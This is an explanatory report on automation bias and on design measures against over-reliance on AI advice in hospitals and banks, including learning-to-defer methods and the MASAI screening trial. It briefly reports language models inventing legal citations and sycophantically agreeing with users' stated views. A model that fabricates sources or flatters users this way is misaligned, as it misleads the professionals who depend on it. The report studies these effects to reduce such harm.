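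Marks that draw a radiologist's attention are useful when they are right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas and detect breast cancer more accurately. A hospital can't easily keep this benefit without the harm, because a radiologist who gives more attention to marked areas has less left for the rest of the image.

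### Advice from a machine and advice from a colleague

Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to settings with automated aids. Her experiment doesn't establish that, because it compared students with an automated aid to students with no help. No group had a human assistant who called out the events and sometimes missed one.

Gaube and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of wrong advice affects how physicians respond to it. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, of which six were accurate and two were inaccurate. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Human experts wrote all the advice. To compare sources, the study changed only the label, which attributed the advice to either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

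Physicians did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both inaccurate suggestions and 28% got both cases wrong. In the less specialised group, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. Physicians often felt less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice, so some apparently doubted it but followed it anyway.

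The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its mistakes. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid and still followed its false instructions. Both groups relied on advice more than their opinion of it would suggest, so a hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI has learned little about how they will use it.

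This experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion from a trusted source can mislead people whether or not the source is a machine. But it took place online with eight cases and no live conversation, whereas a real colleague can answer questions or admit to being unsure. It also provides no evidence about omission errors. In practice, a colleague and a machine may differ mostly in how often they give advice. A radiologist consults a colleague about a few difficult scans, but an AI system can comment on every scan for every radiologist in the hospital and repeat the same mistake to all of them.

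### What fluent language adds

A score of 58 gives the loan officer no reasons to assess, but a language model can write him a page of them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people mistake polished writing for reliability. Language models imitate an expert's confident tone, structured answers and citations, even when they make up facts. A human colleague's writing gives some indication of how much they know, because someone who hasn't read the file will usually write a vague memo about it. But a language model can write a precise, confident memo even when it has retrieved the wrong person's credit record.

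Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked up each case, but a correctly formatted citation looks as if somebody has already checked it.

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This weakens an obvious defence against anchoring, which is to form a view before asking for advice. If the officer tells the model that he is inclined to refuse the caterer, it may supply reasons for refusing, and he will mistake what is mostly his own opinion for a second opinion. Forming a view first would help him more if he didn't tell the model what it was.

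Direct evidence on wrong advice from language models is still limited. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received model suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of its cases, while the other received unaltered suggestions. The physicians could choose when to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately despite their training. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

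It also cannot show that fluent wording was to blame. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative. Sánchez considers this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A researcher could test it by giving one group a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis as a well-written paragraph.

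In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. This counts against a simple version of the theory that fluent text persuades people, because if it reliably persuaded physicians, they should have accepted more of GPT-4's right answers too. Poor prompts may be part of the reason, or perhaps fluency persuades people mainly when they have no firm view of their own. Either way, people also lose accuracy when they reject good advice.

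### Why people reject good advice

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people may under-rely on AI because they overestimate their own ability, remember a system's past errors, cannot see how it reached a result, or were already uncomfortable with automation. Researchers call this reluctance "algorithm aversion". *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI predict how often they accept its recommendations. This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the radiologists who rated AI advice lower but followed it anyway. The two findings could both be true if a general attitude matters across many decisions but is too weak to outweigh a specific diagnosis on the screen.

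A system's failures also affect people more strongly than its successes, as Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment. This makes sense if a failure reveals a weakness that will recur, but not if it was a rare accident.

Rejecting good advice can cause many errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which an aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. If people accepted advice at those rates from a system that is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions they would correct 43 of its mistakes and overturn 222 of its right answers.

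False alarms give people a more immediate reason to ignore a system's warnings. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez cites a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, or about seven false alarms for each real one. That many false alarms could lead nurses to ignore the alerts, though these figures don't show how many did.

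Even a much better model can produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model detects 90% of them but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. It will raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. A nurse who sees only the alarms will therefore find the model wrong most of the time.

The hospital can raise the alarm threshold, but then the model will miss more patients, and staff who depend on it may miss them too. Taib and colleagues recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not increase, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. But with a given model, lowering the threshold to catch more cancers usually means marking more healthy tissue too.

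## Presenting advice so that people check it

A bank often cannot make its AI system more accurate, but it can change how and when its staff see the system's advice. It can add an explanation, hold back the advice, display the system's confidence, or train staff to expect mistakes. Each measure should lower the share of wrong advice that staff accept (w in the accuracy formula) without greatly reducing the share of right advice they accept (c).

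A test that measures only overall accuracy can hide a failure to help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a bank adds explanations to its system's loan recommendations, and a loan officer then accepts an extra five in every hundred, regardless of whether they are right. If the system is right 90% of the time, he accepts 45 more right recommendations and five more wrong ones in 1,000 applications, so his accuracy rises by four percentage points. But he is no better at telling good advice from bad, and instructing him to trust the system more could have had the same effect.

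### Explanations

An explanation gives the officer the apparent reasons for a recommendation. For example, the software might highlight the caterer's low balances in January and February beside its advice to refuse her. The designer hopes the officer will look at the evidence before he accepts the conclusion, and notice that the highlights omit her recovery in April.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores. They therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that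 was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its choice. Such explanations tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the test questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the AI's mistakes about books, so they learned to rely on it less. Replacing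 the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher made no significant difference, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

Another version gave reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. An officer who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right decision.

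In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that such results are disappointing because checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task. To judge a written argument about a test question, for instance, a person has to read the question and think it through. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance if checking them took much less effort than doing the task.

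One study tested this kind of checking with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them, correctly in 80% of cases. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, the drawn path reduced over-reliance. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, perhaps because people could solve those without much help. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance at any size, because following it took too much work. In a small follow-up, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit.

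In an experiment with 114 people, participants also followed wrong advice less often when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This supports the idea that people skip checks partly because the reward is too small to justify the effort. A bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close should expect them to read few explanations, even good ones.

The maze experiments don't contradict those by Bansal and colleagues, because a line through a wall shows at a glance that the answer is wrong, whereas highlighted words in a review do not. But Vasconcelos and colleagues built their AI so that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path, and a real system's errors may not be so visible. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two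 methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The officer could check such an explanation carefully, find it sensible and still wrongly refuse the caterer. He would be safer with a chart of her balances over two years, which he can read in seconds without relying on the system's explanation.

### Evidence next to the answer

Language models make this choice more pressing, because they can produce a plausible explanation for almost any answer. Some services therefore also supply the documents behind the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations and source documents in fact-checking. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. One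 group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents that the model had used. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation changed these figures significantly. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and only three never opened one. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of language models in which participants clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Those sources were links to outside pages, while here the text appeared in the same window. Convenience may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed.

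The explanations made people less likely to check the documents. In the control group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw explanations. Many people apparently read the summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. They didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts as a result, but participants who trusted the model more, and so most needed to check it, tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

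Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. Participants could also choose "do more research" without doing any. A loan officer would have to spend 20 minutes on the research, so he would probably choose it less often. Documents can also mislead. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

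### Making people think before they see the advice

Explanations and documents help only people who decide to look at them. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Medicine already had some, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in three designs:

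- The person decides first, then sees the advice and may change the decision.
- The person waits 30 seconds for the advice.
- The person sees the advice only after clicking a button to ask for it.

Having the loan officer decide first works against anchoring, because he reads the caterer's accounts before he learns that the system would refuse her. Delaying the advice gives him time to form his own view but doesn't require him to. Showing the advice only when he presses a button is the mildest design, and the hope is that people pay closer attention to advice they have asked for.

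Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals by overlooking the main source of carbohydrates. The table compares people who had no AI, people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and people who used one of the three forcing designs, which included the same explanation.

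| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter when people chose which ingredient to replace. For the whole answer, which included the replacement, the share of people who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who saw none.

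Across all meals, forcing did not improve accuracy. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient for about 67% of the meals with right advice, compared with 72% when the advice appeared at once. That estimate is rough, but it shows that the value of friction depends on how often the system is right. Suppose friction again led to a gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 points on right advice, but the system was right 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, people would correct 19 more mistakes and make 45 new ones. On these figures, friction reduces accuracy once the system is right more than about 79% of the time. A bank whose system is more accurate than that might still want friction for its largest loans, where accepting a wrong recommendation costs far more than rejecting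 a right one.

Friction also takes time. A wait of 30 seconds on each of 80 applications adds 40 minutes. If the officer decides before seeing the AI's advice, the work can take as long as it would without AI, although the officer stays in practice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the quicker ones may work as well as the slowest, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

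Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. They also reported trusting these designs slightly less and being slightly less interested in using them, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence that people dislike what helps them is a correlation. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

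Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys demanding thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups became much better at picking the ingredient, so the difference between them is less clear than the main finding suggests.

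A person may also know too little to benefit from a pause. A loan officer who has only lent to farmers may think hard about a caterer's accounts and still see nothing wrong with the refusal. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) propose giving a language model a profile of the user's expertise so that it adds more warnings in fields where the user is weak. When given a computing specialist's profile, the models they tested intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. No people took part, so the test shows that models can follow such a profile but not that the warnings make anyone check more.

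### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display puts a figure such as "80% sure" beside each recommendation. The officer can then spend his limited time on the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. For this to work, the figures should be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are right. If only 60% are right, the system is overconfident and the officer will check too little.

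Confidence figures need to be calibrated, but they also need to tend to be higher for the cases the system gets right than for the ones it gets wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time and marks every recommendation "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help an officer choose which files to open.

In Bansal and colleagues' review task, the AI's confidence was a reasonably good guide to where it was wrong. Its raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using a separate set of reviews whose answers they knew. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was then right on 24 of the 25 where its confidence was higher and 18 of the 25 where it was lower. Someone who checked only the less confident half would have seen seven of its eight mistakes. The eighth would have been hard to catch because nothing in the display suggested a problem.

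It is less certain whether people use confidence scores well. Participants who saw both the recommendation and its confidence score got 89% on the beer reviews, better than the AI (84%) and people working alone (82%). Human-AI pairs beat both the person and the AI in only a minority of cases. But no group saw the recommendation without the confidence score, so the score may have contributed little to the result. Buçinca and colleagues tested advice with and without confidence scores. Among participants who received advice at once, those who also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not have significantly different results from those who never saw it.

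People respond to confidence figures even when the figures carry no information. Warren and colleagues chose their eight claims so that the model's certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. An overconfident system could therefore do more harm with a confidence display than without one. Words can have a similar influence. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people over-relied less on language models that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but".

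Models are poor at recognizing their own errors, so one option is to have other models rate their answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach with 72 physicians. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating shown was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

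Physicians who saw both the benchmark figure and the case ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the two cues together, either could be responsible for the gain, though only the ratings could help a physician identify which of the six recommendations to doubt. The overall score also doesn't show whether the cues led physicians to reject some correct advice.

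The result has only been published as a preprint and could be too favourable. First, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. Second, half of the recommendations were wrong. If the light on a real ward is green for 95 patients in 100, physicians may stop looking at it or take green as permission not to check. Even so, the rating adds little work for the physician, less than most forms of friction.

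### Training users

Training takes place before people see any particular piece of advice and is meant to change how they respond to it. A hospital might warn its physicians that language models invent facts and teach them to check a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. All 44 physicians in the trial in Pakistan that Sánchez describes had taken such a course. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

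In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with errors in half of its cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The drop in score on the altered cases alone was probably about twice as large. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

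Because the trial had no untrained group, these figures do not show whether the training helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented nearly half of the harm. If they would have lost 14 points, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse, perhaps by making physicians overconfident.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial designed to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. The trial was not designed to test the AI training course that all its participants had taken. Such a test would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either correct or altered advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, with 60 physicians, but they had all been trained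 in AI too.

The trial shows that a hospital cannot treat a 20-hour course as sufficient protection, even though training 100 physicians this way would take 2,000 working hours. Other experiments suggest that telling people about errors has limited effect. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's false instructions despite her warning. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every participant practice with the AI, including some wrong suggestions and immediate feedback, but people still accepted wrong exits in the largest mazes. Longer practice on a system's real mistakes might work better, since people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip checks in the work Manzey and colleagues describe.

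### Which measures have the best evidence

Making wrong advice easy to detect has the best experimental support. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggested path through a maze reduced over-reliance in two separate groups of people, and that changing the effort of checking changed over-reliance in the direction they had predicted. But checking a loan file differs from checking a maze, and a bank can rely on this evidence only as far as it can build a check as quick and conclusive as seeing a path cross a wall. The evidence is mostly negative for ordinary explanations, which only give reasons, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that this remains true when a language model writes them.

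Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing directly with immediate advice and found that it substantially reduced over-reliance on one of two measures. However, this was a single experiment with laypeople, short suggestions and a simulated AI, and it found no improvement in overall accuracy.

Ratings from other models come third because the evidence for them comes from one trial, in which the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. But that trial is more relevant to a hospital introducing a language model than the maze and meal experiments are, since it tested physicians with a recent model. Such a hospital could reasonably try ratings first and measure the results on its own cases. A system's own confidence score has less support, because Bansal and colleagues did not isolate its effect and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit.

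General training in AI ranks last because the trials of trained physicians have not established its effect. This evidence does not justify cancelling an existing course, but a hospital that runs one has good reason to test it by giving it to some new staff a few months later than others and comparing how often each group accepts wrong advice.

If the ratings prove reliable, the hospital could also withhold any recommendation that the other models rate poorly and leave the physician to diagnose that patient without it.

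## Dividing cases between people and AI

A hospital that withholds doubtful recommendations could also let the AI system decide the cases it handles well, without anyone checking its decisions. Deferral is a rule by which an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. For example, a bank's software might decide the clear loan applications itself and send the unclear ones to a loan officer, without a recommendation that could mislead the officer.

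Deferral prevents the officer from overturning the system's right answers on applications he never sees, and leaves him more time for the others. But nobody catches the system's mistakes on the applications it decides alone.

### When the AI should decide alone

The bank should let the system decide an application when that costs less, on average, than asking the officer:

AI's chance of error × cost of an error < officer's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of review

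Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 20 euros of the officer's time, and he errs in 8% of cases. Passing him an application then costs 0.08 × 1,000 + 20 = 100 euros on average, so the system should decide when its chance of error is below 10%. This limit is the officer's error rate plus the cost of review as a share of the cost of an error, here 8% + 2%. If an error costs 20,000 euros, the review adds only 0.1% and the limit falls to 8.1%.

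The officer's 8% error rate is an average over all applications, but the system passes on only some of them. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 applications are easy and 300 are hard, and that he errs in 5% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. Reviewing a hard application then costs 150 + 20 = 170 euros on average, which raises the limit to 17%. For an easy one, the limit is 7%. A bank that used a 10% limit for all applications would let the system decide some easy ones that the officer could decide at lower cost. It would also send him some hard ones that the system would decide better, such as those where its chance of error is 12% and his is 15%.

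Errors also differ in cost. Lending to someone who doesn't repay could cost the bank most of 20,000 euros, while wrongly refusing the caterer might cost it 200 euros in lost interest. With these costs and an officer who errs in 8% of cases, the limit for refusals would be 18%, so the system would refuse many people without anyone reading their files. The formula omits the caterer's own loss unless the bank includes it.

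### Learning to defer

To apply the rule, the bank has to estimate the chance of error on each application for both the system and the officer. Older methods estimated only the system's chance of error. In rejection learning, which dates to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s, a model gives no answer whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which a model's training also takes account of the person who receives the cases it passes on. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A fixed uncertainty threshold would send patients with those tumours to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to using a fixed threshold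 when the person's expected error is the same for every case, which is seldom true of a real doctor or loan officer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method for training one model to predict and to choose who decides. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for passing the case on. All the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

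loss = −log(output for the right answer) − log(output for passing on)

The second term counts only in cases that the person decided correctly. The model therefore learns to give a high output to the right answer, and also to passing on the kinds of cases that the person usually gets right.

Suppose that 70% of applicants like the caterer repay, and that the officer judges 80% of them correctly. Mozannar and Sontag's proof implies that the best outputs for "will repay", "won't repay" and passing the case on are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which is 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44 when scaled to sum to 1. The officer gets the case because passing it on has the largest output. This is the same rule as before with no review cost, but the bank can add a review cost.

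Training both parts together also lets the model focus on cases the person finds difficult. If the officer is excellent with farmers, the model can learn about caterers instead. This matters most when data are scarce. In an image-recognition test with a simulated expert and 2,000 training pictures, the model and expert combined were 70.1% accurate after joint training, compared with 62.3% when one model was trained to predict and another to anticipate the expert's errors.

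The method needs past cases with both the true answer and the person's own decision. A bank has its officers' decisions but lacks the true answer for the applicants they refused. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer human decisions, with 5,000 pictures that people had labelled and 50,000 that had only the true answer. A second model learned where people tend to err and filled in the missing human decisions. The combined accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a method based on the confidence scores of separate models and about 95.2% for people alone. But the jointly trained model passed 48% of the pictures to people, while the separate models passed on 21%. At 1,000 euros per error and 20 per review, the extra accuracy would be worth 12 euros a case and the extra reviews would cost about 5.60.

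Later methods are easier to use. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers a two-stage version that adds deferral to an existing model and can choose among several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a fee for each expert, so a bank could weigh a junior officer against an expensive specialist. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral model by using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of one.

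Mozannar and Sontag proved that their method finds the best rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With a simple model, however, the method could miss a perfect division of cases even when the model was able to represent it. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses both situations with new training losses.

Even a perfect choice of who decides can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with cases where the model has one relevant fact and the person has another. The officer may have learned by phone that the caterer has a new contract, while the software has found an undeclared debt. A good decision needs both facts, but under deferral either the officer or the software decides with only one of them. The bank could show the officer what the software found, though he might then anchor on it.

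### The MASAI trial

Most tests of learning to defer use simulated people. The main field test of dividing work by an AI score is MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that used a fixed threshold rather than a learned deferral rule. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

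In the AI-supported group studied in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score throughout. At scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but under the protocol, radiologists were to display the marks only after reading the image themselves.

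The AI therefore determined only whether a second person would review a woman's case, and never cleared her by itself. This gave it much less authority than software has when it can refuse a loan.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this rate after follow-up.

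| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and almost the same number of false positives. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but did not establish a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also treats the fall as non-significant.

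The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after the follow-up ended or at a later screening, or would never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

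The types of cancer give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. The expert panel sees a benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6), and no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

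MASAI also cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work, because the AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious findings, as Lund University explains. Hernström and colleagues also showed radiologists the AI's scores, hoping to bias them so that they would miss fewer cancers at high scores and raise fewer false alarms at low ones. A hospital that copied only the sorting could save reading time but would have little reason to expect a 29% increase in detected cancers.

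The radiologists' judgement also mattered. Under the protocol, they were supposed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls. The trial involved 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, and one AI product in one region of Sweden. A screening programme that already uses a single reader could not save work by removing a second reading.

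### Where the division breaks down

Deferral depends on the system's estimate of its own errors. Suppose a system estimates a 5% chance of error on restaurant loans but gets 14% of them wrong. The bank will leave those loans with the system at an average cost of 140 euros each, when the officer would have cost 100. Checking calibration across all loans may not reveal the problem if the system overestimates its error rate on loans to farmers.

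A model can also become overconfident during training. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the approach of Madras and colleagues to an image task and found that the model learned never to defer to the expert. It fit its training images almost perfectly, so its measured error fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same. The bank could reduce this risk by measuring the model's errors on applications it had not trained on.

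Dividing cases by confidence can also make a system less fair than either the model or the person alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a simulated moderator on tweets, some of them in African-American English. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone, 3 for the moderator alone, and 45 for the two together. A bank could miss such an effect if it tested its software and its officers separately for discrimination.

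A reliable system can become unreliable when its cases change. The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63 in the outside evaluation that Sánchez cites, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it decide which patients could go unexamined would have been dangerous.

Software updates can also unintentionally change how work is divided. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, while the newer version gave 93.5% that score. A hospital that installed the update and kept its threshold would send more of these cancers to two readers, but another update could send fewer. Having a human read low-scoring mammograms also seems important, because the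 older version would have missed about 13% of these cancers if it had cleared every mammogram scoring 9 or below by itself.

The division can also make the person worse at reviewing cases. Once the officer receives only hard applications, each takes him longer and he gets no easy ones in between, so his error rate and the cost of review may rise. He also loses practice on easy applications. Fatigue adds to the problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

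Two recent methods try to allow for fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with every further case they receive. The system learns when giving a person a hard case is worth the extra fatigue, while keeping their workload within upper and lower limits. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier deferral methods at the same workload, but their simulated people recover overnight and never during a shift.

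Mou and colleagues trained a model on sequences of cases so that it learned how a person's accuracy changes, and gave it the person's recent results. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled pictures, their method raised combined accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over standard learning to defer, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Such a system has a person's results only for the cases it passes on. If it classifies the officer as tired and stops sending him applications, it cannot detect his recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check. They also warn that a system that takes over from a tired expert reduces human oversight just when its mistakes may go unnoticed. Employers could also use the record of a person's errors to monitor workers, they warn.

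### Widening authority in stages

A bank can limit these risks by giving the system authority over a few cases and expanding that authority as evidence accumulates. At first, the system could make decisions that have no effect while the officer decides every application, so that the bank can compare their decisions. The system could then decide small loans on which its estimated error is well below the limit, while the officer checks a random sample. The bank would let the system decide larger loans or applications from new kinds of customer only after testing it on them.

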